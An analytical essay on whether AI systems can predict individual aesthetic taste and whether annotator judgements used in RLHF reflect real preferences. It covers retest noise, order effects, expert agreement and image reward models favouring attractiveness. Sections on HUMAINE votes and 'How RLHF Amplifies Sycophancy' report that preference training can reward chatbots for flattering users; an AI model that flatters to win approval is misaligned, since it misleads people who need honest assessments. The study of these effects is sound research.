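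The table shows the average distance between the predicted and actual ratings of the test photographs.

| Program | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Image-only | 0.561 |
| Full system without the interview | 0.552 |
| Full system | 0.549 |

The full system had a 2.3% smaller error than the image-only program on average and did better for 70% of the participants. The improvement was statistically significant but tiny on a scale from 1 to 5. For photographs that people had rated 5, the top score, the error fell by 21% on average, although there were only 59 such ratings.

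Abe and colleagues say the interview was crucial because, without it, their system no longer did significantly better than the image-only program. This is weak evidence, since removing the interview raised the error by only 0.003 points. The image-only prediction mattered far more, since the error rose to 0.619 when the researchers removed it and kept the interview. Their language models date from 2025, so newer ones might make better use of an interview.

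People did badly at the same task. Each participant studied the 255 rated photographs and the interview summaries of five others, then predicted their ratings of the test photographs. On average, these predictions had larger errors than those of all the programs, and larger errors than using the average rating of the other 29 participants. For 22 of the 30 people, both the full system and the image-only program beat the best of their five human predictors.

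Abe and colleagues report that people predicting another person's ratings of photographs erred towards their own ratings. For each photograph, the researchers subtracted the other person's rating from both the prediction and the predictor's own rating. The two differences were positively correlated in every case but one.

However, this measure can produce a positive correlation even if predictors ignore their own taste. Suppose Jun guesses that Mika rated every photograph 3. When Mika has rated a photograph 5, Jun's guess is too low, and Jun's own rating is probably also below 5. When Mika has rated a photograph 1, Jun's guess is too high, and Jun's own rating is probably also above 1. If Jun's and Mika's ratings are equally spread out and correlate at 0.40, the measure will be about 0.55.

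The bias is still plausible, because the women in Vienna may also have let their own taste influence their judgments of what other people would like. A better test would use photographs that Mika and most other people rated the same and check whether Jun's guesses are higher for the ones Jun likes.

### Can a program know someone's taste better than they do?

At least two weeks after the first session, the participants rated the 45 test photographs again. On average, the full system's predictions were closer to the original ratings than the participants' new ratings were. Abe and colleagues conclude that a program may capture someone's taste at a given moment better than that person can later. They raise the possibility that AI could become "a deeper interpreter of human aesthetic sensibility than humans themselves".

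We should expect a good program to beat the retest, because a retest contains noise from two ratings and a prediction has to cope with the noise from only one. Suppose that a person's stable value for a photograph is v, and that each rating adds independent noise:

first rating = v + e₁

second rating = v + e₂

A perfect predictor would always answer v, so its error on the first rating is e₁. The difference between the two ratings is e₁ − e₂. If the standard deviation of the noise is σ, this difference has a variance of 2σ² and a standard deviation of √2σ, or about 1.41σ. If the noise follows a bell curve, the average errors have the same ratio. For example, if σ is 0.5 points, the perfect predictor misses the first rating by 0.40 points on average, and the person's own second rating misses it by 0.56.

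A program can beat the retest without being perfect. If its mistakes about the stable values are independent of the noise and have a standard deviation of s, its errors in predicting the first rating have a standard deviation of √(σ² + s²), which is smaller than the retest's 1.41σ whenever s is smaller than σ. In the example, a program with s equal to 0.4 would miss the first rating by 0.51 points on average. It would beat the retest even though its estimates of the person's taste would be nearly as far off as a single rating.

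Beating the retest suggests that the program's prediction is closer to the person's stable taste than a single later rating is. But the program has pooled 255 of the person's ratings, while the retest relies on one quick answer per photograph. Averaging several of the person's ratings of each photograph makes the comparison fairer, because it reduces the noise in the retest too.

| Way of predicting the first rating | Typical error, compared with a perfect predictor |
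|---|---|
| The person's exact stable value | 1.00 |
| The average of four later ratings | 1.12 |
| One later rating, adjusted towards the person's average | 1.31 |
| One later rating | 1.41 |

The adjustment in the third row helps because unusually high or low ratings are partly luck, so the best guess from a single rating is less extreme than that rating. (The figure assumes a retest correlation of 0.71, as for the Vienna paintings.) Programs trained to reduce their errors learn to make this adjustment, but a person rating a photograph again has no reason to make it.

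The image-only program also beat the retest, so the result doesn't depend on the interview or on any verbal description of the person's taste.

The programs had another advantage because they were trained on ratings from the same session as the ratings they had to predict. If someone felt generous that day and gave everything an extra half point, a program could learn this. Participants took the retest after an interview about taste, and after studying other people's tastes and predicting those people's ratings of the same photographs. They strongly agreed that the interview had helped them understand their own preferences more clearly. Wilson's students chose different posters after explaining their tastes, so some of these participants may also have changed their minds. If they did, their later ratings would reflect their current tastes better than the program's predictions would.

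Noise can also differ between the two rounds. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* reports that people's repeated beauty ratings vary more when the set of pictures is larger. Abe and colleagues' participants first rated 300 photographs and later only 45, so the second round may have been less noisy. The expected ratio would then be somewhat below 1.41 but still above 1.

A retest is more useful for estimating how well any program could do. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset for predicting individuals' tastes across different kinds of images, includes 12 items of each kind that every annotator rated twice. If the noise is the same both times, dividing the average difference between the two ratings by 1.41 gives a rough estimate of the smallest error a program could achieve. For example, a retest difference of 0.60 gives a minimum error of about 0.43. A program with an error of 0.55 would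 be below the retest difference but could still improve by about 0.12.

### Prediction and understanding

A program can predict someone's choices better by learning their biases. When the visitor with the left-hand habit values two paintings equally, a program that always predicts the left-hand one will be right 73% of the time. A program with a perfect model of the visitor's values but no model of the habit can only guess, so it will be right 50% of the time. Choosing between these programs by accuracy would favor the first, although the second is a better guide to what the visitor values.

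Predicting ratings accurately also doesn't show how people arrive at them. Iigaya and colleagues' weighted sum of 13 chosen features did about as well as their neural network, which learned from the images. Zhang and Kreiman, in *Beauty is in the eye of the machine*, nevertheless call the network a breakthrough in understanding how people might judge beauty, noting that it captured the 13 features without being trained on them. This shows that the network contained information about the features, but not that the network and people use it in the same way.

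Brain scans provide some more direct evidence that the brain uses a painting's features to judge it. In *Neural mechanisms underlying the hierarchical construction of perceived aesthetic value*, Iigaya, Yi and colleagues (2023) had six people rate 1,000 paintings each in a scanner. Activity in the early visual areas mostly followed simple features such as colour and contrast, while later areas responded relatively more to features such as concreteness. But features often occur together, so a weight on contrast might reflect a liking for something else that high-contrast paintings tend to show. Researchers could test this by changing only a painting's contrast and seeing whether people's ratings change as the model predicts.

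The ratings limit what a program can learn. The people in the scanner saw each painting for three seconds, so even a perfect model of their answers would predict only what they like at first glance, not what they would like after learning more about the paintings.

Abe and colleagues suggest that people could save a model of their taste and use it later to predict how their younger selves would have judged something new. They also warn that such models could oversimplify tastes that change over time, or fix them in place. Hume's reader loved Ovid at twenty and Horace at forty. A model trained on the reader's choices at twenty could keep recommending Ovid, and if the reader mostly chose from its recommendations, the new choices would make the old prediction look right.

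## Whether the judgements collected for AI training are preferences

Companies that train chatbots and image generators usually pool judgements from thousands of annotators rather than model one person's taste. They pay or recruit these annotators to compare or rate outputs, and treat each judgement as evidence of what people prefer. Because few annotators judge the same output twice, it is hard to rule out that some answers reflect chance, the order of the options or the wording of the question, or that some annotators had no preference at all.

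### From an annotator's pick to a trained system

In a typical task, an annotator reads a question with two AI-generated answers, A and B, and says which is better. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a version with five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". For other datasets, people rate one answer at a time, often from 0 to 100.

Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. They adjust it until the differences between its scores predict the annotators' picks as well as possible, usually with the Bradley–Terry model. Then they train the AI system to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call the whole procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Many AI leaderboards use the same kind of comparison.

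*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sets out three assumptions behind RLHF: annotators have preferences about the answers, the task captures those preferences, and pooling the judgements of people who disagree recovers something true. Researchers have debated pooling much more than whether annotators have preferences to pool. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* adds that annotators' judgements may also depend on their beliefs about what the AI system can do. For example, an annotator who expects a robot to fall off a narrow ledge might prefer that it take the long way round.

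Pooled judgements are often very stable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbots' answers, repeatedly split its judgements into random halves, and the two halves gave nearly the same results, with a reliability of about 0.97. This doesn't show that any one annotator would give the same answer again, and the same is true of average beauty ratings of photographs.

Direct retests of such comparisons are rare. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people returned after three days and repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the overall figure could easily be off by 10 points, but the results suggest that many mild preferences don't last three days.

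### Answers with no preference behind them

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people who answered the same political questions months apart gave almost unrelated answers. They seemed to answer without having an opinion, and researchers call such answers non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this idea to AI training and sort annotators' answers into four categories. Their examples come from PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbots' responses.

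| Category | What lies behind the answer | What a test would show | Ratings by one person of the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Nothing: the annotator answers because the task requires it | Ratings change when the same item comes up again | A chatbot's reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Ratings change with the wording | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
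| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a badly designed task | Ratings change with the order of the options, or reward obvious failures | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine preference | A real view, perhaps not yet settled | Ratings hold up across times, wordings and orders | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

They also suggest checking whether a person's answers to different questions about the same value are consistent. None of these tests would detect annotators who each interpret the question consistently but differently from one another. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, both can pass every test while judging different things.

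To measure inconsistency, the researchers looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

Both rates probably overstate the problem. In PRISM, the two answers were practically identical in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs. In the other 71, the person may have given different scores because one answer was better. Across a wider set of about 44,000 PRISM pairs, the rate is 55%, but this figure probably has the same flaw, since it stays at 55% even when the prompts are identical. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests asked for different things. For example, one request was about how a school records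 grades, and the other was about which personal details the school keeps on its pupils. A person could reasonably rate the second as more harmful.

The researchers then examined the 44 PRISM cases in which the same person had rated the same answer from the same chatbot inconsistently. They classified 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as measurement artefacts and 2% as genuine but unsettled preferences. These shares do not apply to the whole dataset, because the selection excluded the consistent ratings we would expect from genuine preferences. One person can also count several times, since three different ratings of one greeting make three inconsistent pairs.

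All 44 cases had failed the same test, so the researchers had to assign the categories by reading the content. They classified every inconsistent rating of a greeting or thank-you as a non-attitude because they couldn't think of any preference someone might have about one. That is plausible, but the person who rated the greeting 10, 50 and 100 may have been rating the mood of the conversation, or may have found the same cheerful reply charming once and irritating later. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently.

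### Wording and the verdicts that flip

The other three pairs in PluriHarms asked for nearly the same thing in different words. About 17% of the ratings on these pairs differed by more than 30 points.

| What both requests asked about | Average harm ratings | People whose two ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
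| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

For the app, many people changed their ratings a lot, but about equally in both directions, so the averages barely moved. This behaves like noise, and collecting more ratings would deal with it. For the reactor, the average fell by 15 points, and more ratings would only confirm the gap. The wording may have biased people, or they may have seen a real difference between the requests, since only the one they rated higher mentions ignoring alarms. One person rated that request 100 and the other request 0.

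For 18.6% of requests, removing inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on whether the request is harmful. To measure consistency, the researchers grouped the requests by theme, such as privacy, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random sets of that person's ratings. They didn't use repeated ratings of the same request. But requests on the same theme can differ in how harmful they are, so someone who rates five privacy requests 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because each is worse than the last will look less consistent than someone who rates all five 90.

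The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators. The majority verdict changed for 17 requests when they drew the panels only from the more consistent half of annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 is 18.6% of about 150. If so, removing the less consistent half changes only about 11% of the verdicts, and removing a random half might also change some.

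The more consistent half of raters also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes pooled verdicts too lenient. But some people may condemn a whole topic, which would make them look consistent and raise their ratings of milder requests about it.

### Replies to critics

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that carelessness alone wouldn't explain the inconsistency, which persists among annotators who pass attention checks and depends on the content and wording. They also argue that retests are affordable, since a project with a budget of $5,000 could repeat 5% of its items for another $250. They expect human judgements to stay important for safety and personalisation even if developers increasingly train AI systems on tasks with checkable answers.

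Another objection is that existing methods work well enough because errors average out over many judgements. The reply that systematic influences don't average out is correct, but the researchers concede that nobody knows how common these influences are in other datasets, or whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would produce better reward models.

The objection they take most seriously is that a better statistical model of noise could account for the inconsistency. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a random utility model can treat this as a weak preference. They accept this for views that people form on the spot, but argue that such a model can't distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from a reaction to the wording.

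This reply is more convincing about wording than about missing preferences. If annotators have no preference between two greetings and pick at random, they will choose each one half the time, and the reward model will correctly learn that neither is better. But if something irrelevant decides their picks, the model will learn a preference they don't have.

### Order effects

One irrelevant influence is the order of the options, as with the museum visitor who favours the left-hand picture. Researchers can guard against it by randomising the order, as *LLMAdBench* did. Each answer then appears in the favoured position about half the time, so the habit adds noise but no longer favours either answer.

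Order effects are easy to measure in AI judges, the language models that developers use in place of human annotators, because researchers can show them the same pair in both orders. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) found that an AI judge agreed with people 63% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69% when it came second. *TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) showed six AI judges pairs of graphic designs in both orders. The judges picked the same position both times, and therefore a different design, in 44% to 87% of pairs, depending on the judge.

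*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that the effect is strongest when the options are close in quality. It also describes how a word such as "more" or "less" in a maths question pushed language models towards that answer. The researchers could show that the wording caused errors because the problems have correct answers. They could not check this in the same way if the question were which poster is more beautiful.

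### What 50,000 votes can predict

The largest of these studies is HUMAINE, which Prolific runs. Prolific sells access to participants for online research, so it has a commercial interest in showing that human judgements are worth collecting. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) explains the method. Participants choose a topic and chat with two anonymous chatbots at once, sending both the same messages. They then say which did better on the task, on style, on how smoothly the conversation went, on trustworthiness and overall. They can also declare a tie, so people without a preference can say so. Participants declared ties in 65% of the trustworthiness comparisons, but in only 10% of the overall comparisons.

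Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* covers 50,769 non-tied overall votes from a run with 23,707 people and 51 chatbots. The researchers tried to predict each vote from features of the conversation, such as length, flattery and an AI judge's quality scores. Their best programs predicted about 66% of the votes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing.

They tried several ways to do better:

- They asked an AI judge to read both conversations and pick the winner, and also gave it the person's explanations of earlier votes. This changed the accuracy by about one point.
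- They looked for hidden groups of people with different preferences, which didn't help.
- They had a language model explain votes whose outcome it knew, turned the explanations into new features, and scored those features without revealing who had won. Accuracy fell by 1.4 points.

The last result resembles the experiments in which people fluently explained choices they had never made. The language model's explanations sounded convincing, but they didn't help predict votes.

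Prolific also found that a single overall impression accounts for 65% of the variation in people's answers on the form, and suggests that this explains the 66% limit. The two figures are probably close by coincidence, because a share of variation and a share of correct guesses are different quantities. If both the predictions and the judgements followed a bell curve, a program that explained 65% of the variation would correctly pick which of two options people liked more about 80% of the time.

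Nobody yet knows how much of the remaining 34% is noise and how much is taste that the programs failed to measure. Prolific says it would need to ask the same people about the same comparisons again to find out, and it hasn't done so. In the small retest in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people preferred the same answer again 68% of the time, which shows that the share of noise could fall anywhere in a wide range.

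| How people might choose | Chance of the same pick twice | Best possible prediction |
|---|---|---|
| They pick their usual favourite 80% of the time in every comparison | 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% | 80% |
| They always pick the same answer in 36% of comparisons and toss a coin in the rest | 36% + 32% = 68% | 68% |

If HUMAINE's participants are about as consistent as those ten people, a limit of 66% could mean either that the programs capture nearly all of the participants' stable taste or that they miss a good deal of it.

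### Stable ways of judging

Prolific found stable differences in how people judge chatbots. In 42% of votes, nearly every answer on the form favoured the same chatbot. In 41%, some answers favoured the chosen chatbot and the rest were ties. In 17%, the person picked one chatbot overall but preferred the other in at least one respect. People who had voted in one of these patterns were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to vote that way again, even about other chatbots and topics.

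Knowing how someone tends to judge still didn't help predict which chatbot they would pick. Some of this stability may also have little to do with taste, since a person who wants to finish quickly and clicks the same chatbot on every line will produce the same pattern every time.

Age, country, education and ethnicity together explained only about 1% of the differences in how people judge. This is compatible with Petrova and colleagues' finding that a chatbot's rank in one age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, because small differences in preference can change rankings. If 52% of younger people and 48% of older people prefer one chatbot to another, the two age groups will rank the pair in opposite orders, but someone who guesses a person's vote from their age will be right only 52% of the time.

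### The reward for flattery

An AI judge scored the HUMAINE conversations for flattery, among other things. For each standard deviation by which a chatbot was more flattering than its opponent, its odds of winning were 1.33 times as high, or 1.12 times after adjusting for each chatbot's overall strength. After that adjustment, that much extra flattery raised the chance of winning an otherwise even contest from 50% to about 53%. Doing more to achieve the user's goal raised it to about 56%, and longer answers did slightly worse.

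Prolific attributes the gap between 1.33 and 1.12 to weak chatbots that happen to flatter. But weak chatbots lose more often, so including them would make flattery look less rewarding. More likely, the pooled figure is too high because some chatbots that win for other reasons also score higher for flattery. Either way, a reward model trained on the pooled votes could learn to value flattery more than people do.

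Even a small reward can matter, because training pushes the system towards whatever scores highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows in an idealised model that training makes the system more agreeable if annotators, on balance, favour answers that agree with the user over answers that are true. It also conjectures that this bias is strongest when people judge answers to their own prompts. HUMAINE's participants judge answers to prompts they wrote, so independent annotators might reward flattery less.

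Whether the reward for flattery is a bias depends on what the person wants. A flattering answer serves someone who shares a poem with a chatbot for encouragement, but someone deciding whether to send the poem to a publisher needs to know if it is bad. People can also enjoy flattery and wish they didn't. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* cites the economist Albert Hirschman's argument that people have preferences about their own preferences, which a single vote can't record.

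Prolific separates preference from taste, which it describes as the ability to tell a good answer from one that people merely like. It counts a vote as tasteful if the winner was more effective without being longer or more flattering. There were about 2.5 such votes for every vote that went to a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering. This is encouraging, but an AI judge decided which answers were more effective, and the definition only works if enjoying flattery is never good taste.

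### Asking experts instead

Experts seem less likely than ordinary annotators to answer without having a view. Wu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste*, asked three experts to compare 250 pairs of items, including posters, brand designs, book covers and technical diagrams. All three agreed on 247 pairs. Their majority verdicts became the correct answers in TasteBench, a test of whether AI systems can tell good work from bad.

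A program that always chose the first item would have scored 95.6%, because the researchers had usually put the better item first. One that looked only for giveaway words in the file names would have scored 91.2%. Wu and colleagues discovered these flaws themselves. Five AI systems that judged the pairs scored between 94.8% and 97.2%, hardly better than always choosing the first item, but they saw the pairs in random order, so their scores don't come from position.

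Randomising the order doesn't make the pairs harder. All five AI systems matched the experts on every pair of brand, book and technical items. The experts had also chosen the answer the researchers intended on all 225 pairs that the researchers checked for this. The experts' near-unanimity therefore shows mainly that the researchers had paired obviously good work with obviously bad work. It is evidence that experts can recognise large differences in quality, much as Hume thought that nobody sensible would rank Ogilby equal to Milton.

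Wu and colleagues also planned to drop any pair on which fewer than 60% of the experts agreed. With three experts and two options, at least two always agree, so this rule could not remove any pairs. With a larger panel, it would remove the pairs on which experts' tastes differ most, and the test would make taste look more uniform than it is.

Experts agree much less when the choices are closer. For the graphic design dataset *TASTE*, two groups of five professional designers compared images that four current AI systems had made from the same instructions. The designers earned about $90 an hour, roughly six times what participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* earned. They judged 80 sets of images for each of nine criteria, including colour harmony, typography and whether the layout followed the instructions.

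| Vote among five designers | Share of pairs | If everyone chose at random |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 17% | 6% |
| 4 to 1 | 36% | 31% |
| 3 to 2 | 47% | 63% |

In these votes, any two designers picked the same image about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Zhu and colleagues report that a designer sided with the majority 74% of the time, but that majority includes the designer's own vote, so random choices would give about 69%. A designer agreed with the majority of the other four about 60% of the time, counting ties as half. A small program trained on the designers' choices matched the panel's majority 61% of the time, so it may already predict the panel about as well as another designer would.

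The designers' agreement was highest, at about 61%, on whether the image contained the right text, correctly spelled, and lowest, at about 55%, on colour harmony. This fits Hume's story of the key in the wine cask, since expertise helps most where there is something to find. Overall, the designers agreed about as much as ordinary people do when they rank kinds of sushi.

Careless clicking is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Each designer compared all six pairs in every set of four images, and none ever preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone clicking at random would do so in more than half of the sets. But nobody asked the designers to judge the same images again on another day, so the disagreement could still be a mixture of personal taste and passing impressions.

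Zhu and colleagues also argue that the designers did not form camps with opposing tastes. Opposing camps tend to produce circular majorities, in which most designers prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but these were no more common than expected by chance. Each group had only five designers, so this is weak evidence about designers in general.

Paying experts for their time reduces carelessness, and their training helps them notice faults that others miss. But developers still have to decide whose taste an AI system should learn. A company that makes posters for design studios has good reason to follow designers, but a parent decorating a child's bedroom may not want what designers prefer. And when five designers split 3 to 2, the verdict that enters the training data may depend on which five the developer hired.

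## What image models learn from majority taste

Developers combine people's votes between pairs of pictures into a single score, then train image generators to raise it, so a 3 to 2 vote can influence thousands of later pictures. People with minority tastes may then get pictures that suit the majority, sometimes even when they ask for something else.

### From comparisons to pictures

Most image generators start with random noise and refine it step by step into a picture that fits a prompt, the user's written description. They first learn to do this from a huge collection of captioned images. Human comparisons usually come in later. Lee, Millon and colleagues, in *Krea 2 Technical Report*, describe how Krea, a company that makes image tools, uses them:

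1. Annotators see two images and pick the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a Bradley–Terry reward model on these picks, as they do for chatbots.
3. The generator makes several images for one prompt, and the reward model scores each of them.
4. Training makes the generator more likely to produce images like those that scored above the group's average, and less likely to produce images like the rest.
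5. The last two steps repeat over a large and varied set of prompts.

Suppose four pictures of a harbour score 11, 9, 8 and 4. The average is 8, so training pushes the generator towards whatever distinguishes the first picture and away from whatever distinguishes the last. If annotators tend to pick sunsets, the generator will gradually add them to harbour pictures even when users don't ask for them.

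Krea combines scores for beauty, prompt-following, readable text and correct structure. Lee and colleagues added the structure score because rewarding only beauty and prompt-following can produce pictures that look fine at first glance but contain extra fingers or malformed limbs.

Training image models on preferences is common. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) found in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* that at least ten of the 18 generators on a leading ranking of downloadable models in August 2026 had gone through some form of preference training.

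### How pooling handles disagreement

Suppose 100 people compare three pictures, A, B and C. Sixty value A at 10 and B at 0, the other forty value A at 0 and B at 10, and everyone values C at 6.5. They compare every pair equally often and always pick the picture they value more.

| Picture | Value to the 60 | Value to the 40 | Average value | Comparisons won | Reward model's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
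| A | 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 60% | 0.27 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 40% | −0.27 |
| C | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 50% | 0 |

C has the highest average rating, though it is nobody's favourite. A majority prefers A to each of the other pictures, by 60 to 40, but A is worth nothing to the other forty people. Choosing C creates the most total value, but only if a 10 represents the same value for everyone, which we can't tell from people's choices. If each person could have their own favourite picture, everyone would get a 10.

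Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people's preferences differ, a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on unlimited pairwise comparisons ranks options by how often each would win against the others on average. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count.

The Borda count can disagree with the majority because it depends on which other pictures people compare. Suppose we add a fourth picture, D, which everyone values at 6. A beats D 60% of the time, but C beats D every time. C now wins 67% of its comparisons and A still wins 60%, so C gets the highest score, although 60 people prefer A to C.

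It also gives annotators a reason to misreport their taste. With the original three pictures, the forty people who like B best could claim to prefer C to B. C would then win 70% of its comparisons and overtake A, and these people would get a picture worth 6.5 to them instead of one worth 0.

If everyone valued C at 5.5 instead of 6.5, they would make the same picks, but A would have the highest average value. No method that uses only the picks could tell the two cases apart. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone, however many, aren't always enough to recover the ranking by average value. Pairwise training recovers this ranking when people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every picture. Noise may fit this description, but personal taste often doesn't, because some pictures divide people far more than others.

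Tuning the generator can then exaggerate the majority's lead. A's score is only 0.27 above C's, which gives A a 57% chance of beating C. A generator trained only to maximise the score will nevertheless make pictures like A every time, so every picture will suit the 60% majority even though tastes are split 60–40. Developers can reduce this effect by limiting how far training moves the generator from its starting point.

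Lee and colleagues saw a related narrowing in a language model that Krea trained to expand short prompts into detailed ones. Such a model can settle on one safe style that scores well, so they added a reward for variety. When they reduced this reward too much, the pictures quickly became more alike.

### Asking for an ugly picture

A popular default would matter less if users could override it by saying what they want. Guo, Qian and colleagues tested whether they can in *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (2026). They took 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model add features that annotators usually mark down, such as poor lighting, blurred detail or negative emotion. Ten image models then generated each scene from both the original and the altered caption.

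The researchers gave each reward model the altered prompt and both pictures, and checked whether it gave the picture that fitted the prompt better a higher score. They used the same language model that had altered the captions to label which picture fitted better, and its labels agreed closely with people's judgments. The table includes two models, BLIP and CLIP, that only measure how well an image matches a text.

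| Model | Learned from human preferences | Better-fitting picture scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 97% |
| CLIP | No | 91% |
| PickScore | Yes | 85% |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76% |
| MPS | Yes | 71% |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 57% |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38% |

BLIP and CLIP succeeded, so the prompts weren't too hard to interpret. Several of the reward models were built from models like these, so training on preferences probably reduced their ability to match pictures to unusual requests. HPSv3, a reward model from 2025, did worse than guessing.

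HPSv3 might simply have given low scores to clumsy AI pictures, so Guo and colleagues also tested 2,928 photographs whose blur, grain or odd exposure seemed deliberate. A generator made a clean picture of the same subject for each photograph. HPSv3 scored the pictures against a prompt that specified the unusual effect, but the clean pictures still averaged 5.9 points higher than the photographs, on a scale that runs roughly from 0 to 15.

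Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23 on HPSv3, while typical AI images made to look beautiful score about 10 to 15. Roughly 10,000 other paintings averaged 5.86, enough to rank tenth of 12 on a leaderboard of image generators. These low scores may still be accurate predictions, since many people might well pick a glossy AI landscape over *The Scream*. But they are a poor measure of artistic merit, and a generator trained to raise its HPSv3 scores will be a poor tool for someone who wants a picture as bleak as Munch's.

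HPSv3's developers also removed much of the disagreement from its training data. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators first had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists. The developers then kept only pairs for which confidence in the annotators' shared verdict exceeded 95%. Every pair in the example with A, B and C would have failed this test. The filter is useful for removing pairs on which people were guessing, but it also removes pairs on which their tastes firmly differ.

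DanceFlux, a generator tuned partly on HPSv2.1, often failed to follow the altered prompts. About 64% of the time, its picture from the altered prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture from the plain caption did. It could draw happy faces but often failed to make faces look angry, frightened or sad. Google's Nano Banana handled both the unusual requests and the negative emotions much better, and it also makes polished conventional pictures. A generator can therefore default to a popular style and still follow requests for something else.

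### Attractive faces

People may also judge a picture by something other than what they are asked about. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces and told them that AI had generated all the images, though two faces in each set were real photographs. The researchers compared the rankings of these two photographs, since neither could contain AI mistakes. People tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked about "image fidelity/quality". The tendency was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference.

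Participants rated the faces for attractiveness only after ranking them, so the rankings may have influenced the ratings. In the choice blindness experiments, people rated a face more highly once they believed they had chosen it.

Picking the more attractive face is a reasonable way to express an aesthetic preference, but it misleads developers who use those choices to compare the image quality of different generators. Mannering and colleagues simulated a leaderboard from their participants' choices. When the AI faces were much more attractive than the photographs, the AI faces led by 124 points, which corresponds to winning about two thirds of comparisons. When the photographs were slightly more attractive, the two were nearly level. Real leaderboards cover many subjects besides faces, so the simulation shows a possible distortion but doesn't measure its size in practice.

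To see whether reward models had learned the same tendency, the researchers used software to alter 40 facial features, one at a time, in 100 faces. For four of the five reward models, including HPSv3, attractiveness was the feature most closely related to the score. The relation was weakest for ImageReward, whose developers had asked annotators to consider fidelity, harmlessness and how well the image matched the text. PickScore's annotators were told to "Click the image you personally prefer." This suggests that the wording of the question matters, although the datasets differ in other ways.

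Changing one feature with software can accidentally change others, but HPSv3's scores also rose with attractiveness in ordinary photographs (correlation 0.35). In one example, four reward models gave a higher score to an attractive face with misshapen irises and unnatural teeth, made by a 2022 generator, than to an unattractive face with no obvious flaws, made by a 2026 generator.

A generator guided by such scores can produce the opposite of what was requested. Mannering and colleagues left the generator unchanged and searched for starting noise that led to a higher-scoring picture. With the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face", one generator at first produced faces with an average attractiveness of 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, according to a program trained on people's ratings. After 20 rounds of searching for a higher HPSv2.1 score, the average was 0.87. In a smaller test with several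 prompts, 61 faces changed from male to female and 3 changed from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger.

The researchers then tried to correct the scores by adjusting for each face's predicted attractiveness. For pictures from one generator, this reduced the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3's score from 0.33 to 0.09. They made the normative assumption that attractiveness should count only when the prompt mentions it, which a user who types "a portrait of a woman" and hopes for a beautiful one might not share.

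### Whose ratings make up the average

Developers also use aesthetic scores earlier, to decide which images a generator learns from. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) examined the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a widely used program for scoring images. Stability AI trained the earliest versions of its generator Stable Diffusion on images selected with this program.

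Like the rule that picks C in the example, the predictor learned from average ratings instead of comparisons. About 60% of its training images were photographs from an online competition, with around 210 votes each. Most of the rest had only one rating, usually from an AI enthusiast. Christoph Schuhmann, the founder of the non-profit LAION, built the predictor alone and chose its design and mix of data largely by his own taste. A high score therefore isn't good evidence that most people would like a picture.

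Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score about 81,000 works from WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, and counted those that reached 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted realistic city scenes, 208 reached it. Only 1 of 762 works by Picasso did, and none of Salvador Dalí's 479. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached even 6.

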